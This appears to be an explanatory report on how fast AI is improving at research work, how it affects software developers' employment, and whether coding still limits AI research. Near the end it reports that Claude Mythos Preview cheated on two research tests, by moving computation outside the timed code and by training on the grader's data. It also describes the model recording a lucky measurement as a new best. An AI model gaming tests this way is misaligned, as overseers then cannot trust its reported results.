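The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table gives nearly the same rate. Horizons went from four minutes to 27 hours in 32 months, which is 8.7 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

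### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

The tests are becoming too easy to measure models' abilities precisely. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a model passes nearly all of them, the data can't show whether its horizon is ten hours or fifty. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that METR often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take people. Measuring those times properly would mean paying several experts to spend days on each task.

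A few tasks can also change the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a post critical of the older test set, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. It points out that many of these were machine-learning problems and hacking exercises, which AI companies train their models on for commercial reasons. One or two extra successes would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. This could happen without a company cheating, but the horizon would then overstate how well the model does on work it wasn't trained for.

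METR's estimates depend heavily on the tasks it uses, as its January 2026 revision shows. After enlarging the set of tasks, METR (2026) raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, using a third set of tasks, is about 110 days.

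The growth rate of time horizons is nonetheless much better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. For the November figure, that would put the best models' horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error wouldn't affect the doubling time, because it would change all the horizons by the same factor. However, the reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong.

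Results from inside OpenAI raise a different doubt. Its agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, while the best public models METR has tested succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks. If success at OpenAI falls with task length as steeply as in the example above, its agents had a horizon of only about three hours in October, and that horizon was doubling roughly every five months.

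Several things could produce this gap. OpenAI counts a task as a failure if somebody stepped in, even if the agent might have finished it alone. OpenAI's researchers also know their own systems, while METR's testers are new to the problem, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer a day. Real work also comes with vague instructions and results that no program can score. METR found earlier that agents do substantially worse when all of their work is assessed instead of just whether it passes automatic tests. OpenAI's figure is the better guide to how much work AI does inside a company today.

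### Running experiments and choosing them

Some research work suits AI as well as METR's tasks do. In an Anthropic test, Claude tries to speed up the training of a small language model. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, while fixed checks make sure the output stays correct. By April 2026 it had reached a 52-fold speed-up, which is impressive compared with earlier models but does not mean that Anthropic trains its products 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have presumably removed most of the inefficiency from the code for a large training run.

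The experiment that Clark described was an entire small research project, in which a team of Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves.

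The agents worked far more hours than the two people. That is a real advantage of agents, since a company can add them much more easily than it can add researchers. But having a clear measure of success helped the agents more. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to improve. Most research questions don't come with such a measure, and finding a good one is often much of the work.

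To test judgment more directly, Anthropic found 129 moments in sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Various models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared each proposal with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With only 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

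Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a score above 50% on this test does not mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows in advance which kind of moment they are in, and if the two kinds were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% overall. The comparison between the two models is more informative because both faced the same cases, and it suggests that Claude is getting better at judging what to try next.

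METR's November tests included some more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, as METR's own researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But an AI that can improve someone else's investigation at a given moment, as Claude did in Anthropic's test, is still some way from thinking of an investigation worth starting.

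The difference may come from training, since no automatic check can reward a model for picking a good research direction, which might take a year to show results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This statement is better evidence that people still make the large decisions than the company's records of what its agents write. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text the agents produced in August, but that share would be small even if they did much of the planning, because deciding to cancel a project takes one sentence and building it takes thousands of lines.

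### Does the help save time?

An AI system can do much of the work without saving much time, if people spend the time it frees up on writing instructions and fixing mistakes. In early 2025, METR tested this with a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues published that July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

In one trial, sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut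 it by 20%.

The trial is out of date as evidence about how much today's tools speed up work. Its models had time horizons of about an hour, and its participants knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The gap between their estimated and measured speed still matters, because companies continue to ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and gives METR's research as one reason. If its employees misjudged their speed by the same proportion as METR's programmers, they were producing 2.7 times as much, not four. But the error could easily be a different size with tools this much better.

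METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the slowdown had disappeared, but both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the trial's estimates of the speedup from AI are probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI on half of their tasks. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. These were probably the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but regards the trial as weak evidence of how much.

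It is now redesigning the experiment and trying other methods, such as automatically analysing the transcripts of coding agents to estimate how much time the agents saved. This method lets programmers keep their tools, but a person or a model has to guess how long the work would have taken without the agents.

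## Are software developers losing their jobs?

Software developers as a group are not losing their jobs, at least in the United States, which has the most detailed figures. The number of Americans who program for a living was still growing in late 2025, though much more slowly than before 2022. Companies are hiring far fewer young developers, but AI is only one possible reason. Job prospects have also worsened for young people in other office jobs that AI can do, so the figures don't show that developers are being automated first.

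### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used these records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% in relative terms since generative AI came into wide use, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of software developers of that age fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan's summary of the study.

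A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision with data up to June 2026. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms. The economists sort occupations into five groups, based on GPT-4's ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the group most exposed to AI, and cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed.

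Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample.

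The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell too, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly have Claude carry out tasks, and did not fall where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing some junior workers.

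National surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP payroll records. In the ADP records, young people's employment grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers. The payroll finding is therefore more reliable for young developers than for young workers in general.

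### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

In the most detailed criticism, *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that nearly half of the decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. That was only seven months after ChatGPT's release, and companies could hardly have reorganised their work around it by then. Job postings for the most exposed occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its sharpest series of interest rate rises in forty years.

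Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it stops hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. No new 22-year-olds arrive to replace the 25-year-olds who turn 26, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

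The Stanford economists replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), which reports that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and covers workers of all ages, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected young office workers. They concede more on timing. Once they allow for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

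The economists' better argument is that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where a hiring freeze should affect exposed and unexposed occupations more evenly because they depend on new recruits to a more similar extent. The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 points to 9. That could mean graduates have had other troubles since the pandemic, or that AI is best at the textbook knowledge graduates bring to a first job.

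Two other explanations apply especially to developers. One is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Software was the only sector in which hiring more than doubled in 2022, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, so some decline was likely afterward. The other is a US tax rule that took effect in 2022. It made developers more expensive to employ by requiring companies to deduct research spending, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of all at once.

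Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer both points by leaving out all computer occupations, which barely changes the result (19.0 points instead of 19.3). This supports their finding about exposed workers in general, but over-hiring and taxes could still explain much of what happened to developers. In their February reply, they attribute the fall in young developers' employment to "various factors".

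### The official count

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto used the government's monthly household survey to count workers of all ages whose occupations rely heavily on programming. There were about 5.7 million in late 2022. The number of these workers had been growing by about 4.9% a year. After ChatGPT's release it grew by about 1% a year, and it stopped growing in the industries that employ the most programmers.

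Some of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the technology industry. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many programmers there would have been if they had remained the same proportion of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank. Relative to that benchmark, the number of programmers grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before. Over three years, this adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer programming jobs than there would otherwise have been. The same slowdown appears in industries that employ few programmers, where the tax change probably mattered less.

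Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the people concerned would have found other work, and firms may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to help them later. The estimate also depends heavily on how Crane and Soto define a programmer, and about half of the results lose statistical significance when they widen or narrow the definition. The gap becomes large only in mid-2024, which fits the later date in the Stanford economists' reply, but a formal test places the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

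### Who gets hired now

The job site Indeed had 28% fewer software development postings on 1 May 2026 than in February 2020, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026). But Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, found that software development postings rose almost 15% after Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while postings of all kinds fell 7%.

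Beginners have benefited little from the recovery. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, 69% of software postings were for senior positions, compared with about 14% of postings across all occupations, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel during the earlier slump. So the preference for experience appears most clearly in the recovery, when AI tools were much better.

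*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings for software engineers have risen 44% since January 2024, while hiring has fallen 17%. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to recruit. Employers may also be advertising jobs they have little intention of filling, which AI makes easier. Openings may have stopped growing too, since technology companies had fewer in November 2026 than in March.

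### Did developers go first?

If AI were automating developers first, their jobs should have declined earlier or further than other jobs exposed to AI. The table shows how job postings on Indeed changed between 2020 and 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

| Sector | Change in postings |
|---|---|
| All jobs | +10% |
| Banking and finance | −7% |
| Sales | −8% |
| Hospitality and tourism | −18% |
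| Marketing | −19% |
| Software development | −34% |

Software job postings fell the most, but they had also had the largest boom. Hospitality postings fell about as much as marketing postings, although a language model can't clean a hotel room or serve a meal, so postings depend on much more than AI. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 but have generally had the largest rebound over the past year.

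Demand has fallen in some occupations close to software development and risen in others. Curry (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow*, reports a steep fall in security job postings through September 2026, though postings for developers had been rising in the spring. Rachitsky finds that demand for designers at technology companies is at a record low, while openings for product managers, who decide what a team should build, have grown 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers.

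The payroll records are the fairest comparison because they cover many occupations in the same way. The gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, so young people in other exposed jobs must have lost ground too. Young customer service workers began falling behind at about the same time as young developers. Developers are therefore among the first workers whose careers AI may have affected, but they don't stand out within that group.

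### Why cheaper code can create jobs

Even if AI makes every developer much more productive, employers may want more developers. Suppose 100 developers write 100 programs a year, and the price of a program is the cost of the labour. AI then doubles what each developer can write, which halves the price. Employers need only 75 developers if customers now buy 150 programs a year, but 150 developers if they buy 300. The number of developers stays at 100 if customers buy 200 programs, which means they spend the same amount on software as before.

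Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If productivity rises by a factor of *A* and prices fall to match, the number of jobs is multiplied by *A*^(ε − 1). Employment grows when ε is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Nobody knows the value of ε for software written with AI. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run, because businesses need time to invent uses for cheap code. Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, is already optimistic. She told a conference that demand was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI (Fortune, 2026).

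Bank tellers are the standard historical example. Cash machines took over much of their work, but the number of American tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. Changes in regulation and the savings from cash machines encouraged banks to open more branches, and each branch still needed some tellers. Crane and Soto show that the number of tellers would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of the banking workforce. So the machines replaced tellers, but the growth of banking kept the total from falling.

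The same effect makes employment a poor guide to how close full automation is. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on each program, so that a developer can write ten times as many. If customers buy twenty times as much software at the lower price, the number of developers doubles. But once AI can also do the remaining 10% more cheaply than developers can, employers need no developers, however much software people buy. The number of jobs could therefore be at its highest shortly before it collapses. Employment could also halve long before full automation if customers already have most of the software they want.

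### Hiring at the AI companies

Frontier developers are too few to show up in these statistics. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people, many of whom are not programmers. Even six times that number, to allow for start-ups and AI groups at other large companies, would be less than 2% of American programmers.

The AI companies' own headcounts are more informative. Public reports from early 2026 put the number of employees at about 4,000 for OpenAI, 6,000 for DeepMind and 2,500 for Anthropic. Mentat counted roughly 5,000 at Anthropic in mid-year, which suggests that its staff doubled even as Claude took the lead on more of its research and development. However, the two Anthropic figures come from different sources and don't show how many engineers it hired.

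Mechanize, the company Erdil and Barnett co-founded to automate all work, is also hiring. In July 2026 it was advertising for junior software engineers at a base salary of $300,000, according to a sponsor's notice in Sumner (2026), *July 2026 links*. One advertisement is weak evidence about the market, but it shows that a company committed to replacing workers still saw a use for inexperienced workers.

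The work has changed more than the number of people doing it. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing their own. Other employers seem to be moving the same way, since more than 47% of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. Reviewing code takes experience, which may be one reason so many of the new openings are for senior developers. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that companies have good reason to keep their current staff, because long-serving employees have the unwritten knowledge needed to use AI well. Ordinary turnover can also shrink a team within a few years without the cost of dismissals.

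Continued hiring is good evidence that the AI companies still need people, but we can't tell from it how long they will. A company racing to build better models has reason to hire as long as people can do anything useful that AI cannot, and an engineer who directs a team of agents may be worth more than one who wrote code alone. Hiring could therefore stay strong until AI takes over the directing and reviewing too.

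## Is writing code what holds AI research back?

Writing code still holds AI research back, but it is probably no longer the main constraint. Estimates from 2026 suggest that AI lets Anthropic's researchers get 1.5 to 3 times as much done. For AI to increase their output much further, it would have to get better at deciding what to try and which results to believe.

Sceptics point out that a good engineer can already turn a clearly described idea into working code within hours. A coding agent saves those hours, but it doesn't supply the idea, find the exact version that works, or distinguish a real improvement from a lucky run. If a researcher has one important idea every two months, faster coding may only let them test more unimportant ones in between.

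Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects models to be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). He thinks this would make experiments far easier and good ideas much more valuable than good execution, but wouldn't make the models themselves very different in nature. He adds that today's best researchers are known for being able to implement their ideas in complicated infrastructure. So engineering has been a constraint until recently, even for people with good ideas.

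The speedup from faster coding depends on how much of the research work is coding. Researchers don't know in advance which ideas are good, so they also have to code ideas that fail. Suppose a researcher finds one good idea every 40 working days, and each idea takes a day to code. If the researcher has to code and test 20 ideas to find one that works, coding takes up half of the 40 days. If they only had to code the good idea, making coding instant would speed up the research by less than 3%.

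### The limit on gains from faster coding

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher can spend the whole day on the rest of the job, and output doubles. Further improvements in coding can't raise it again. The same limit, 1/(1 − *p*), applies whenever AI does a share *p* of a job. If coding takes 30% of the time, output can rise to at most 1.4 times the original output, and if it takes 70%, to at most 3.3 times.

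The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job and that research needs thinking and code in fixed proportions. The second assumption isn't quite right, because extra code can sometimes save thinking. When a test takes a week to program, it is worth spending two days working out which of five versions is most promising, but if each takes ten minutes, the researcher can try all five.

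The elasticity of substitution, σ, is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the limit of two holds exactly. The higher σ is, the more easily extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking.

### Estimating the gain from Anthropic's code

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implied about its researcher uplift. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it.

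Kwa started with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for output that depends on more than one input:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, and *N* is the amount of everything else researchers produce, such as plans and analysis. The exponent *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa set *β* at a half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked.

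Under this formula, researchers do best if they keep spending the same share of their time on coding, however fast it becomes. So if AI speeds up only the coding, *N* stays the same while *C* rises eightfold, and research output grows by a factor of 8^½ × 1^½ = √8, or about 2.8. This is above the limit of two because the Cobb-Douglas function has a σ of 1, which lets extra code partly substitute for thinking.

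The constant-elasticity production function allows other values of σ:

*Y* = [*β* × *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) × *N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

Nobody knows the value of σ for AI research, so Kwa tried a range. For each value, he worked out how fast coding must have become, and how much time researchers must now spend on it, to produce eight times as much code.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
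|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes between rows, although they describe very different ways of working. At a σ of 0.5, code is a poor substitute for thinking, so researchers cut their coding from half of the day to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must code about 23 times as fast, and much of their gain comes from the extra hours of thinking. At a σ of 2, code is a good substitute, so they spend most of the day coding and need a much smaller speed-up per hour to produce eight times as much code.

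That these two effects cancel so neatly is partly a coincidence. When σ is close to 1, a change in σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

*β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1),

where *M* is the growth in code output. The part in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, which means when *M* = *e*² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. If code output had risen fiftyfold, the estimate would depend heavily on σ.

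Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to argue that thinking can't be a strict bottleneck. If it were, researchers with instant coding would write only twice as much code as before, because any more would be useless. He finds it reasonable to assume that Anthropic's staff code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies a σ of at least 0.5.

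The estimate is much more sensitive to *β*. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.5 if coding was a fifth of the work, 2 if it was a third, and 4.3 if it was 70%. The sceptics are in effect claiming that *β* is small. Kwa's analysis can't show that they are wrong, because it assumes a value for *β*, and he says he is quite uncertain about it.

### How useful the extra code is

All of this assumes a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written before 2025. Kwa sees several reasons it might be worth less.

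AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. Ten of the experienced programmers in METR's trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the middle estimate of 1.83, its real output has increased by a factor of about 4.4. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after adjusting for this and for AI speeding up routine code more than code where mistakes are more serious.

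But longer code probably explains only a small part of the recent growth. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models don't seem to be much wordier than their predecessors. Kwa isn't certain of this, since researchers who no longer have time to read their code may not notice it getting longer.

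People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and an entire statistical analysis redone for one quick check. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and nobody would have spent that long on it. The fixes were worthwhile because the errors were in the service that customers use, but they did little to bring the next model closer.

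For this reason, a large speed-up on the work people now do can go with a much smaller researcher uplift. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between the two. Redoing last week's work without AI might take Anthropic's staff several times as long, but without AI they would have chosen different work. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI was then worth about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

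Finally, the formulas assume that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances the research, which Kwa calls "somewhat dubious". People may write more code because directing agents is fun, or because managers encourage it. This weakens his argument against a strict bottleneck, in which he infers that code is valuable because people chose to write so much of it. Someone confident that thinking is the bottleneck could instead conclude that much of the code was a waste of time.

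Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's who worked on METR's trial, puts more weight on these problems. Rush agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. If AI's code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess. Rush also worries that Anthropic's figure covers everyone who contributes code. Anthropic sells software as well as doing research, so some of the growth probably came from people who build products.

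Kwa concludes that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of around 2.5. His calculation leaves out any help AI gives with other work. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic could settle part of the disagreement with records it presumably has, such as the share of time its researchers now spend on code.

Faster coding also creates new work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It also reports that staff who work with its models have come up with far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. This second report suggests that the sceptics are only half right about what is scarce. Plausible ideas seem to be plentiful at Anthropic, and the difficulty is choosing among them.

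### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can get around much of this difficulty. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2024 the best models could barely solve problems from school competitions. By the autumn of 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 88 hours.

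AI has been best at solving well-defined problems, and much less impressive at building new theories. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, so they value a solution to an obscure problem mostly for the theory it inspires. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone knows why they work. Patel adds that AI progress over the past 15 years hasn't needed much new theory. Answering many small questions might therefore advance AI a great deal even if it did little for mathematics.

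On this view, AI research rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which current models are good at. Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers published it in 2017, but Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks they could have invented it two years earlier. Many of them had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could pass information across long stretches of text and let training run in parallel. If the parts were already known, an AI that kept trying combinations might have found the right one sooner.

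The example relies on hindsight, because we now know which parts to combine. Suppose researchers in 2015 had 30 promising techniques, and the best design used four of them. There would have been 27,405 possible sets of four, even before anyone decided how to fit the parts together. An AI could write the code for all of them, but testing them properly would be much harder, and small tests can miss designs whose advantages appear only in large models. A good researcher would rule out nearly all of the combinations without testing them, and that skill is hard to automate.

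The transformer may also be unusual. Patel later described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared the datasets and model architectures researchers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. This is ordinary machine-learning work that needs no expertise in other fields, and an AI can try many filters and measure which help. The study therefore supports Patel's argument better than the transformer does.

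### Ord's distinction between proofs and questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord drew the opposite lesson from mathematics. He accepts that AI is automating proof, but says there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

Ord points out that the mathematical statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still be working through unimportant ones when the last stars burned out. Mathematicians find important questions without going through the rest, and he thinks this is much of their work. Once a conjecture has been stated precisely, learning whether it is true adds only one bit of information.

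Ord also says AI may be slow to learn which questions are worth asking, because nobody has a good test to train models against. Models might have picked up the skill from reading mathematics or learning to prove things, but Ord sees little evidence either way. He allows that AI might master it very quickly.

Some of the greatest advances in mathematics were simple. Ord says that somebody could have explained the central ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. To him, the delay shows how hard it is to find an idea even when it needs no advanced knowledge. Patel also says that people could have had the idea for the transformer earlier, but he concludes that a persistent machine could have found such an idea.

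Ord's essay is about mathematics, though he compares asking good questions with finding good hypotheses in science. Patel fairly replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do what Ord describes. An AI company also begins with a much narrower question than a mathematician does. It wants a better model, so it can ignore any experiment that has no chance of producing one. But it still has to choose among the thousands of possible experiments that remain.

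### Who decides what counts as better?

Patel's argument depends on being able to tell whether a change has improved a model. Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that finding such a measure is most of the difficulty, because researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that good measures already exist. In pre-training, researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also measure how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

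Patel adds that real breakthroughs improve many scores at once. Researchers built the transformer to beat existing translation systems, and it also worked well for predicting other text and generating images. A trick that works on only one test is less likely to be a real advance, so using many tests gives some protection against cheating.

That protection isn't complete. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on two of its research tests in ways the company hadn't seen on those tests before. In a task to make training code run faster, the model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic's checks caught both cheats, and the company discarded the affected runs. These tests had simple numerical goals. A measure of general intelligence would be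 harder to protect, and somebody would have to notice when a rising score no longer reflected greater intelligence.

### Execution and judgment at Anthropic

Anthropic's reports on its own models support the sceptics, at least as of April 2026. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company said the model's gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", as quoted by Kwa.

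In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic checked these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it could have missed useful contributions that nobody had noticed. It also interviewed the people behind the identifiable advances that made the model unusually capable, and concluded that they had made those advances without much help from AI.

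One of the model's failures shows how it can run experiments without having good judgment about them. A user asked it to make a program run faster. After finishing the useful work, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a stray reading of 7.473 as a new best. The model could plainly run experiments and even recognized that the result was luck, but it continued when a competent researcher would have stopped.

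Outside testers also got mixed results. They gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem that took five main insights to solve. It rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, and the testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same. It missed the fifth partly because it ran short of time, but the testers also blamed poor judgment of its own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses, and overconfident conclusions. The result is encouraging for Patel, because the insights involved real understanding of algorithms. But the task gave fast, clear feedback, which the testers thought might make it especially easy to automate.

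Anthropic also asked 18 employees about the model, and only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents listed taste, checking its own work and managing vague week-long tasks among its weaknesses. A survey this small doesn't prove much. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and how the company had framed it. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Research could therefore accelerate a good deal even if AI's weak judgment keeps researchers in their jobs.

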